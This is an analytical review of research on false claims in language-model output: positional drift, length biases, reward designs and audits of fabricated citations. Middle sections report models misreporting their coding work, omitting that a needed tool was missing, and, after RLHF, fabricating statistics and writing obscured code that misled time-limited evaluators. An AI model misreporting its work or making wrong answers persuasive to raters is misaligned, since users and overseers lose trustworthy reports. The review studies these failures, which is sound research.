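The clearest rise in false claims over the course of an answer comes from models that describe photographs. In *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, Han, Cho and Hong (2026) analysed 1,500 descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, an older model. They treated each sentence as one claim and counted the sentences that mentioned an object not in the picture.

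| Position of the sentence | Sentences about objects that included an invented one | Object mentions that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.67% | 4.12% |
| Second | 10.47% | 6.81% |
| Third | 13.60% | 9.74% |
| Fourth or later | 19.90% | 17.92% |

By the fourth sentence, the error rate was about three times as high as in the first. Part of the increase could come from differences between the pictures. The descriptions averaged only 3.3 sentences, so the last row includes only the longer ones, which may describe more crowded scenes. The model also probably describes the most obvious object first and uncertain background details later. Comparing early and late sentences within the same long descriptions would remove the effect of different pictures, but not the effect of this ordering.

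About 7% of all object mentions in these descriptions were invented, but 22% of the descriptions contained at least one invented object.

Han and colleagues used the trend to design a remedy. Their program keeps the first sentence, then checks whether each later sentence is more likely given the real picture than given a blank picture. It cuts the description off at the first sentence that fails. This reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object from 22% to 11% and slightly improved a standard score for caption quality. Some of that reduction must come from making the descriptions shorter, since any cut removes some errors.

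### Why later claims might be worse

One proposed cause is drift. A language model writes each word based on both the source and the text it has already written, and its own text may have more influence as the answer grows. Yang and colleagues looked for this in the models' attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each part of the text. Llama gave nearly four times as much attention to the last sentence of its summary as to the first or middle one. Mistral, whose summaries didn't decline, gave all three about the same. This fits the explanation, but it is very weak evidence because it compares only two models, which differ in many other ways.

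One remedy, summarising the source in sections and merging the results, raised Llama's score in the last fifth from 64 to 75. But this also makes each piece of writing shorter, so it would help under several explanations of the decline. Another remedy, AdaCAD, adjusts how much the model relies on the source versus its own knowledge. It raised the scores in each of the first four fifths but left the last at 64. If the source's fading influence caused the decline, we would expect AdaCAD to help most at the end.

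Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, propose that models start inventing things once they have described what they can recognise. They studied three models that describe pictures and confirmed that invented objects tend to appear late in the descriptions. Then they cropped the pictures to about a third of their area, which left less to describe. In another test, they put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details. Invented objects appeared earlier in both cases, as expected if the explanation is right.

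The models were also fairly consistent in which objects they invented. When the researchers gave them five different prompts for each picture, about 70% of the invented objects appeared in at least two of the five responses. Random errors that accumulate with length would be less likely to repeat the same invented object.

If this explanation is right, errors should begin where the model's knowledge ends. A five-paragraph answer about Fleming could stay accurate throughout, while one about a little-known colleague of his might go wrong in the second paragraph. On very obscure subjects the model may be guessing from the start, which could explain why Vazhentsev and colleagues found no rise.

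Errors might also snowball, with a model making one mistake and then adding others to stay consistent with it. After writing that the penicillin prize came in 1944, a model might add that the three men received it during the war. Both claims would be false, and the second would make the first look more credible. Errors would then cluster after the first mistake, wherever it occurred.

Average scores by position can't distinguish snowballing from drift or a lack of material, because all three can make the end of an answer worse. Researchers could test for snowballing by changing one true claim in a half-finished answer to a false one and letting the model continue from both versions. Extra errors after the false version would have to come from the altered claim, since nothing else would differ.

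### Wrong answers tend to be longer

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers are usually longer than right ones and vary more in length. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of factual questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Someone who picked one wrong and one right answer at random and guessed that the longer was wrong would be correct about 67% of the time for Llama and 69% for Mistral. A method that generates ten answers and compares their meanings scored 77% and 73% on the same test.

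The paper suggests that models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that early mistakes lead to more. But harder questions may simply need longer answers and also produce more errors. The paper also counted refusals as wrong. Its prompts asked for concise answers, so a right answer could be a single name, while a refusal usually takes a full sentence. Some of the difference in length may therefore come from refusals.

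In either case, the finding doesn't show that length causes errors. If an answer names the wrong person, shortening it won't correct the name. The finding also doesn't show whether longer answers contain a higher proportion of false claims, because the judge gave each answer a single verdict.

The result is still troubling given that Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer. If wrong answers are longer, their length would lead readers to trust them more. However, the two experiments used different kinds of answer, and the extra words in a short factual reply may not affect readers' confidence the way a full explanation does.

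### Misleading readers without a false claim

Every measurement above concerns claims that are false or that the source doesn't support. Besides fabrication, the taxonomy by Shi and colleagues covers omission and pragmatic distortion. Omission can include failing to say that the model is unsure, and pragmatic distortion is the misleading use of true statements.

The history of penicillin could illustrate all three. Dating the Nobel Prize to 1944 would be a fabrication, and describing how the drug reached patients without mentioning the Oxford team would be an omission. An answer could also say, "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and thirteen years later doctors gave it to a policeman." Both statements are true, but together they suggest that Fleming spent those years turning the mould into a drug.

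A checker who tests each claim separately would catch only the wrong date. Shi and colleagues explain that omission is hard to test because someone has to specify what the answer should have said, and that pragmatic distortion is hard to test because someone has to judge what readers would infer. They suggest that a model trying to deceive might prefer distortion for this reason. If so, counting false claims would miss much of that model's deception.

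### False claims that contradict what a model knows

To show that a model places false claims strategically, researchers would first have to find claims that it represents as false. Shi and colleagues list four ways to look for strategic deception: changing the incentive to mislead, reading the model's written reasoning, comparing its stated intentions with its later actions, and examining its internal activity. Reading the written reasoning may be becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information there.

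Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tried to detect deception by asking 16 models pairs of related questions, one hard and one easy. Each model was given a list of made-up people and told who could contact whom. If Ann can contact Ben and Ben can contact Carl, then Ann can reach Carl. The hard question asked whether one person could reach another through a long chain, and the easy one depended on the same key fact. A model's score for deceptive behaviour rose when it got the hard question wrong but the easy one right. A second score compared a model's accuracy when a connection existed with its accuracy when none did. The researchers took a difference between the two as a sign of a hidden goal.

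For most models, both scores rose together as the problems got harder, and more capable models did not always score lower. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score alone can distinguish deception from simple failure, but they argue that high values on both are strong evidence of deception. They may not be, because a model that loses track of long chains and then tends to assume that a connection exists would also score high on both, without any wish to mislead. Since the models only had to answer yes or no, the experiment can't show where a model would put a false claim in a longer text.

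OpenAI's tests of Astra come closer, because the false statement appears in a longer message. The first test, mainly of fabrication, used coding tasks chosen as likely to elicit dishonesty. OpenAI checked whether the models' final messages misreported the work, for instance by describing checks that never took place. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. In the second test, mainly of omission, the models needed a search tool that wasn't available, and Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave this out of its final message.

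In these cases, the model has a record of what it did, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for a false statement than it would be if the model got the date of a Nobel Prize wrong. But the model may still describe the usual steps of a coding task without using that record. OpenAI also reports only how often the messages were misleading, not where in them the false statements appeared.

None of these studies measures where a model places a claim that it represents as false. Shi and colleagues sorted their 50 benchmarks by what the deception was about, how it worked, whether it was strategic and whom it targeted, but not by where it appeared in the text, so their survey doesn't show whether such a measurement exists.

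A direct test could first ask a model short questions, several times each, to find which facts it reliably gets right. The model would then write long answers that required the same facts. Researchers would record where the long answers contradicted its correct short answers, and compare those positions with the positions of errors about facts it consistently got wrong in the short answers. This comparison matters because drift or snowballing could put errors near the end of an answer without any strategy. The test would also have to vary what the model stood to gain if the reader believed the false claim, since a contradiction alone could be a slip.

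The model's internal activity could help separate slips from known falsehoods. Vazhentsev and colleagues built a detector that uses this activity to estimate whether a claim is true. With Llama, it correctly ranked a true claim against a false one about 73% of the time in the long answers about obscure subjects. The detector is too unreliable to judge single claims, but it might reveal a difference in average position between slips and known falsehoods across thousands of claims that researchers had already confirmed to be false.

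## Training experiments on whether models learn to get errors past raters

Researchers can see where false claims fall by examining finished answers, but they have to compare the same model before and after training to tell whether training favoured the false claims that people miss.

### How a missed error can earn a reward

In RLHF, the grader during training is usually a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict raters' judgments. The model being trained writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model doesn't penalize errors that raters usually miss, because it learned from raters who treated answers with such errors as correct.

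Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for where this kind of training ends up:

> new share of an answer ∝ old share × e^(reward ÷ β)

A smaller β lets training move the model further from its starting point. Suppose the reward is the chance that a rater accepts the answer, and β is 0.1. With some invented starting figures, the formula gives this result:

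| Kind of answer | Chance of acceptance | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 20% | 78% |
| Wrong, with a smooth argument | 70% | 40% | 21% |
| Wrong, with a clumsy argument | 40% | 40% | 1% |

The model is now wrong much less often, but raters catch only 31% of its wrong answers, down from 45%, which is a mild form of selection for errors that raters miss.

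The worrying case is a grader that can't tell right answers from wrong ones and scores only the argument. If half the arguments are smooth at the start, training raises that share to 95% but leaves the share of right answers at 20%. The result therefore depends heavily on what the grader can check and whether the model can find the right answer at all. The dispute over the best-known experiment is mostly about these two points.

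### Convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the results. The paper distinguishes three rewards: whether the output is correct, whether a person with limited time accepts it, and the automatic score that stands in for that person during training. Training used only the automatic score, so any trick the model learned had to carry over to people it had never encountered in order to mislead them.

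In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two separate runs. One used a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's judgments of arguments about such questions. The other used a general reward model, which imitated the votes of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models.

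In the second task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test, an average of 34 per problem, but training rewarded it for passing the two simplest. The researchers chose this reward after a trial in which evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests.

The evaluators were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork for the reading questions and 10 students with Python experience for the programs. They had three minutes per reading question and ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments. At the skimming speed Soltan and colleagues measured in medical students, a person could skim little more than a third of the passage in three minutes.

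| Training run | Wrong outputs accepted | All judgments that were mistaken | Rise in acceptance of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. Wen and colleagues calculated the first column only from questions that both the trained and untrained models got wrong, so the rise can't have happened just because training fixed the easy questions and left the hard ones.

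The second column helps rule out another explanation, that evaluators just became more lenient. The reading model was right about half the time. If evaluators had accepted more right and wrong answers by the same amount, the drop in wrongly rejected answers would have offset the rise in wrongly accepted ones, and their error rate would have stayed about the same. Instead it rose, and after task-specific training the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

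Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, made more mistakes judging the trained model's output than the untrained model's, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the results. Lower effort can't explain them either, since evaluators spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model and 540 on each from the untrained one.

Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with real correctness as the reward. The models became more accurate, and the rate at which raters accepted wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the original rewards caused most of the earlier increase, although the comparison used only 160 questions per task.

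### What the trained models wrote

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing. One question was about the effects of moving funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The untrained model defended the wrong answer with general remarks about costs, while the trained model defended it with long quotations full of figures, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the trained model and cited its statistics.

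Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, it more often argued for a single wrong answer throughout or relied on a subtle mistake about cause and effect.

The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. They also passed more of the evaluators' own tests. One wrong program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

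These changes fit selection well, because a coherent argument and a program that passes simple tests both score highly whether or not the model represents anything about the person checking them. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appears. The detector did little better than guessing on their own models. This result gives no support to strategy, but it doesn't rule strategy out, because the detector may not work on other models.

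Evaluators gave one verdict on each output, so their judgments don't show where a false claim appeared or whether nearby true claims helped hide it. The wrong answers also had the wrong main conclusion, whereas the penicillin answer has a single wrong date at the end.

### The missing stories

In an ICLR 2026 paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the effect comes from mistakes in the training setup. They examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task was given the story. Each received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it against the story.

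The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of each story, less than a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them didn't contain enough information to settle the question. In their reproduction of the original setup, the trained model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Training can improve little except the model's argument when the model can't find the answer and the grader can't check it.

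They then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward.

This is strong evidence that the original setup held accuracy down, but weaker evidence about persuasion. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three training runs and did not have people judge the results. The 28% of answers that were still wrong might have become more convincing, as in the mild version of selection.

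In another test, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and prompts but brought back the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance while the reward rose. They say reward hacking had disappeared, because they define it as a rising reward with falling accuracy. But we would also expect a rising reward with flat accuracy if the arguments were becoming more persuasive and the answers were not improving.

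They found smaller problems in the programming task. The training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Even so, they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

In their reply, Wen and colleagues say the flawed reward models were part of the design. They argue that people with limited time can't check a long article either, and that many companies shorten texts to save computing power. They also point out that they never instructed the models to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper didn't mention these choices, and that the task-specific reward model was trained on judgments from people who had help it lacked, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

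The measurements of the evaluators are still valid. They accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained, and the researchers had not tried to make the model misleading. The experiment therefore shows that training against a grader who can't check the facts can make wrong answers more convincing. It doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF does this, because in ordinary training the model can often find the right answer and the grader can often recognise it.

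Graders of long answers probably fall between the two setups. A rater with three minutes for the penicillin answer could look up a few of its sixteen claims, and a reward model without a search tool can check who won which prize only against what it learned in training. A grader with web access, like the one OpenAI used to count errors in realistic ChatGPT answers, is much closer to the corrected setup.

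### Rewards for length

Raters could also encourage embedded errors by preferring longer answers, which have more room for errors. In 2023, Wei Shen and colleagues found that reward models could learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't help. The same year, Keita Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured longer answers when acting as a judge.

People also often prefer longer answers, though usually only mildly. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search and found a coefficient of 0.33 for length. If they scaled length in the usual way, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 58% of the time, other things being equal. The preference was less than half as strong for simple factual questions. *SciArena* (2025), a similar comparison of answers about scientific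 literature, reports a coefficient of 0.14, which would mean a win rate of about 54%.

Even this smaller preference for length may exist partly because longer answers tell people more. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, judged by 102 researchers. The reanalysis controlled for which models wrote the answers, the citations, and how much content each answer had that the other lacked. Length then made no reliable difference to which answer the judges preferred, but distinctive content did.

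Miroyan and colleagues found that users favoured answers with more citations that supported the claims (a coefficient of 0.29), but favoured answers with more irrelevant citations almost as much (0.27). Both figures are correlations from about 800 conversations. If the effect is real, training on such votes would reward a model for adding references whether or not they support its claims.

Language models used as judges often favor longer answers more than people do. In Hou's data, Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers, and telling them to ignore length changed at most 3% of decisions. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when a model judge picked a winner between two answers that people had rated as tied, it chose the longer one 69% of the time. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a gain of 1.3 places in the judges' rankings,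 and of up to three places in long conversations, though some of the longer answers may have been better.

Reward models no longer all favour long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, using short right answers, long right answers and wrong answers of ordinary length. An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer above a long right one.

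Models still write more than they need to. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested 76 models on YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts that call for very short replies, such as "Jupiter" for a question about the largest planet. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest score for excess text, at about 23 characters, while GPT-5.2 scored 87. Newer models tended to be only slightly wordier. The benchmark measures only length, so it can't show whether raters caused the extra text or whether any of it was false.

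Penalising length doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter but more confident, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training. The result comes from one small model, but it shows how removing one bias from a reward can strengthen another. Raters may find a wrong date no easier to catch in a short, confident answer than in a long one.

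### Rewarding factual precision

Developers could rely less on raters' impressions by having a program check every claim and rewarding the model for the share of claims supported by evidence. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) did this with a faster version of VeriScore, which extracts the claims from an answer, searches the web for evidence and uses a language model to judge whether the evidence supports each one. They cut the time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds, fast enough to use during training.

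They describe two ways in which a model can earn this reward without becoming more useful. It can give fewer facts, since one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. It can also change the subject. When they asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration lawyer and that it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

They designed a reward with three parts to prevent this:

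> reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the evidence supports. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and quality count. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

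Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and tested it on six sets of questions. The last column shows how often another model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| What training rewarded | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
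| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with a large weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues chose as their main model the version rewarded for precision and quality but not for detail (λ = 0). It made about half as many unsupported claims as the original and more supported ones, but its average answer still contained about eleven unsupported claims. These results rely entirely on automatic checks, since the researchers judged human checking too expensive.

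In this comparison, rewarding precision alone made the answers less relevant, because the model added general statements that were true but didn't help answer the question. The answers didn't get shorter, possibly because the "+ 1" in the formula discouraged very short ones. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.5, while one with fifty claims, all supported, scores 0.98.

The last row is the most troubling for a reader because each answer contains about six more unsupported claims than the main model's, spread among many more true ones. Precision is almost the same, so a developer who looked only at that would hardly notice the increase.

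The penicillin answer shows how this can happen. Fifteen of its sixteen claims are right. The table gives its score, without the quality component, after different changes.

| Change to the answer | Supported claims | Precision part | Precision plus a large weight on detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 16 | 0.882 | 1.16 |
| Delete the false year | 15 of 15 | 0.938 | 1.21 |
| Correct the year | 16 of 16 | 0.941 | 1.22 |
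| Keep the false year and add sixteen true claims | 31 of 32 | 0.939 | 1.29 |

Under the precision part alone, padding the answer with true claims earns almost as much reward as correcting it. With a large weight on detail, padding earns more. Only the judge of general quality can counter this, and only if it detects that the added claims are irrelevant. A reward can therefore push a model towards surrounding a false claim with true ones even though nothing in the training concerns hiding errors. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether padding made the remaining errors harder for people to find.

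Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, found more evidence that raising precision can reduce useful content. They trained Qwen2.5 14B with a similar precision reward. Its precision rose, but its score for how much correct information it gave fell from 0.66 to 0.53 on one of three test sets. The score rose slightly on the other two, so the loss was less consistent than their description suggests. On the set where the score fell, a reward based only on how truthful each claim seemed cut it to 0.37 while raising precision from 44% to 72%.

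To fix this, they sampled the original model's answers, verified the claims in them, and made a checklist of correct facts for each question. Training then rewarded the model for covering the checklist as well as for avoiding false claims. On that first set, the information score rose to 0.68 and precision to 55%. This reward gives less credit for padding with random facts, because the checklist contains only facts that came up in answers to the same question.

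### When guessing pays

Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that grading can also encourage false claims by treating "I don't know" as a failure. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model that is only 10% sure should still guess. To discourage guessing, a grader has to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses *k* points and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). A penalty of three points sets that threshold at 75%.

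The penalty works only if the grader notices the wrong answers. When raters miss errors, they not only let them through but also increase the model's incentive to guess. Suppose raters catch 30% of wrong answers, about the rate at which Nahar's participants caught minor errors, and score the rest as right. With the same three-point penalty, guessing raises the model's expected score whenever it is more than 17% confident.

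Reward models add to this pressure when they penalise expressions of doubt. Fein and colleagues compared plain answers with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without this phrase than with it. They were also less likely to choose a right answer if it expressed doubt, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A model trained on such scores would get a higher reward for stating a date plainly than for expressing doubt about it, even when the date was wrong.

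In a long answer, a model can leave out a claim instead of guessing. Under the precision part of Chen's reward, adding a claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current score, F ÷ (T + 1). If the penicillin answer had fifteen correct claims and no year for the prize, adding a year would raise the expected score only if the year had at least a 94% chance of being supported. In an answer that scored 0.45, the threshold would be 45%, so the reward discourages guessing least in answers that are already unreliable. Rewarding detail also lowers the threshold, which falls from 94% to 85% for the penicillin answer with the large weight on detail.

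## Audits of fabricated references in published work

Each reference in a scientific paper implies that the cited work exists and, as Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fabricated citations*, that it supports what the paper says. Judging support requires reading the work, but a search is usually enough to find out whether it exists, so researchers can check millions of references. Most references in a list are real, and several experts usually read a journal article before it is published. An invented reference in a published article is therefore an embedded false claim that expert readers missed.

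### The Lancet audit

The largest count of individual fabricated references comes from a letter that Topaz and colleagues published in The Lancet in May 2026. They audited about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a program looked up each reference's identifier, a code that points to one record in a database, and compared that record with the details in the paper. It searched for doubtful references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The researchers called a reference fabricated if none of the four contained it, and merely wrong if the work existed under another identifier.

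An audit of 97.1 million references flagged 4,046 as fabricated, or about one in 24,000, in 2,810 papers. The system's precision was 91%, so several hundred of the flagged references may be genuine. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and for papers from early 2026 (up to the seventh week) it was one in 277.

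Of the affected papers, 2,564 (91%) had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. Papers in the audit had about 39 checkable references on average, so a typical affected paper resembles a forty-claim answer with one false claim. But the fabricated references cluster, since we would expect practically no paper to have three if they occurred independently. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented, each fitted to the narrow topic and credited to real urologists.

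Journals have done little about the papers. Topaz told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that 98.4% of them remained in the literature without correction.

Practical Neurology lists the audit's main limits. The audit left out references without PubMed identifiers and papers outside the open-access collection. The researchers also estimated how many of the flagged references were fake, but not how many fakes they missed. They may have missed many, because an invented paper has no identifier of its own, and the method could catch a fake only if someone had attached one to it.

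The audit also can't show who or what invented the references. The sharpest rise came in mid-2024, about when papers written with AI help would have started to appear. But Topaz and colleagues also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. Eleven papers in one surgical journal had the same two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total.

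### Why the estimates differ so much

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for references by title, which doesn't require identifiers. They checked 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, the archive that the Lancet audit also used. Some titles had failed to match even before ChatGPT, because of garbled text or gaps in the databases, so the researchers treated that earlier failure rate as a baseline and attributed any later excess to hallucination. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on the social science server SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. They projected 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025.

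Zhao's estimate for PubMed Central is about twenty times the rate in the Lancet audit, which found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, or about 0.013% of references. Fakes without identifiers probably explain much of the gap. However, anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would also raise Zhao's figure, such as authors citing more work too recent for the databases to include. Zhao's method estimates a total and doesn't show which references are fake.

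Errors in checking can greatly inflate the number of references that appear fabricated. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work, but has since withdrawn that conclusion in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The original program had misread identifiers in PDF files and recovered no references from 16 of the papers. When İlter used the authors' source files and checked the doubtful cases by hand, only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) turned out to be fabricated.

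Eleven of those 13 fakes were in two papers. If fakes occurred independently at that rate, about 11 of the 50 surveys would contain at least one, because surveys have such long reference lists, but only four did. Zhao and colleagues found a more even spread, with most of the growth in papers where at most a tenth of the references failed to match. The two results are compatible, since a survey with seven fakes among 336 references would also fall in that group.

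Checking references by hand doesn't settle every case. İlter couldn't determine whether four of the references were real. Two of the fabricated ones had a real paper's identifier but invented authors and an altered title, so someone who followed the link would find a real paper on the right subject.

### AI conferences

Several audits have looked at AI conferences, where reviewers should know better than most that models invent references. The best known is by GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding invented references. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers and published 100 confirmed cases from 53 of them in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, though they give the number of affected papers as 51 in one place. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that a GPTZero employee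 reviewed every flagged reference. The company benefits commercially if the problem looks serious, but it published the references, so anyone can check them.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) audited 17,842 papers from three language processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, and found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) built a program called RefChecker and ran it on papers from four machine learning and computer security conferences.

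| Audit | Papers | What made a paper count | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | At least one fake that the company confirmed and published | 1.1% |
| Sakai and colleagues | EMNLP 2025 | At least one fake among references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL conference | 3.7% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | At least two references to non-existent works or with badly wrong author lists | About 5% |

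The RefChecker figure for NeurIPS is over four times GPTZero's, even though Russinovich and colleagues counted only papers with at least two fakes and ignored ordinary mistakes such as a wrong year. The most likely reason is that GPTZero's list is incomplete. The company says it found hundreds of hallucinated references and published 100, so its 1.1% is a minimum. RefChecker's cases, however, are only "likely" hallucinations. Sakai and colleagues also describe their count as a lower bound, because they checked only some kinds of reference by hand.

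The audits also use different definitions of a fake reference. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that an author might give a model a partial description of a real paper and ask it to format the reference. If the model garbled the authors' names, RefChecker could count the result as a hallucination, while Zhao's method would accept it because the title exists. Strict confirmation also lowers the counts. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, confirmed 30 of 464 suspicious references as fake.

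Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted GPTZero's 100 cases by their most obvious fault. Sixty-six matched no real work, 27 mixed real and invented details, four had an identifier that led to a different paper, two contained placeholder text, and one was a plausible title that nobody had written. Ansari reports that every reference combined at least two kinds of fault, and argues that this is why reviewers missed them. But the coding procedure gave every reference both a main and a secondary category, so all 100 had to count as combinations. Ansari also had no sample of fakes that reviewers had caught, so we can't tell whether the ones they missed were more convincing.

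Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in invented references had published 68.8% more than those named in comparable real references. A famous name may well reassure a reviewer. We would also expect such names as a by-product of word prediction, because a program that predicts likely words will tend to produce names that appear often in its training text.

### Court filings

Lawyers have submitted invented references too. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline cited six judicial opinions that didn't exist. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such cases. It held 712 decisions in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

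New cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools, and told Robert that there weren't that many cases, all things considered. The latest figures may still rise as more decisions come to light. Lawyers may also be making mistakes that are harder to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court, which said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or false statements of law. The database includes false quotes and misrepresented cases, as Pfefferkorn notes, but only when a court has dealt with them.

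These errors were found because someone had a reason to look. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) recounts that opposing counsel and the court challenged the citations in *Mata*. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the opposing lawyer noticed six non-existent cases in the opening brief, and the appeal papers contained 23 fakes in all. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, found 22 cases, over a period of about a month, in which courts or opposing parties had discovered non-existent authorities.

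Fake citations could be much more likely to be detected in court than in peer review, because a lawyer who exposes one damages the other side's case, while a peer reviewer gains almost nothing by looking up a reference. Charlotin states that his database tracks decisions about hallucinated content, not all fake citations. It omits filings whose fake citations nobody noticed, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

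### Did the real references hide the fake ones?

The audits show that rare false items pass expert review. Many papers appear as preprints before formal publication, so journals had another chance to catch some of these items. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

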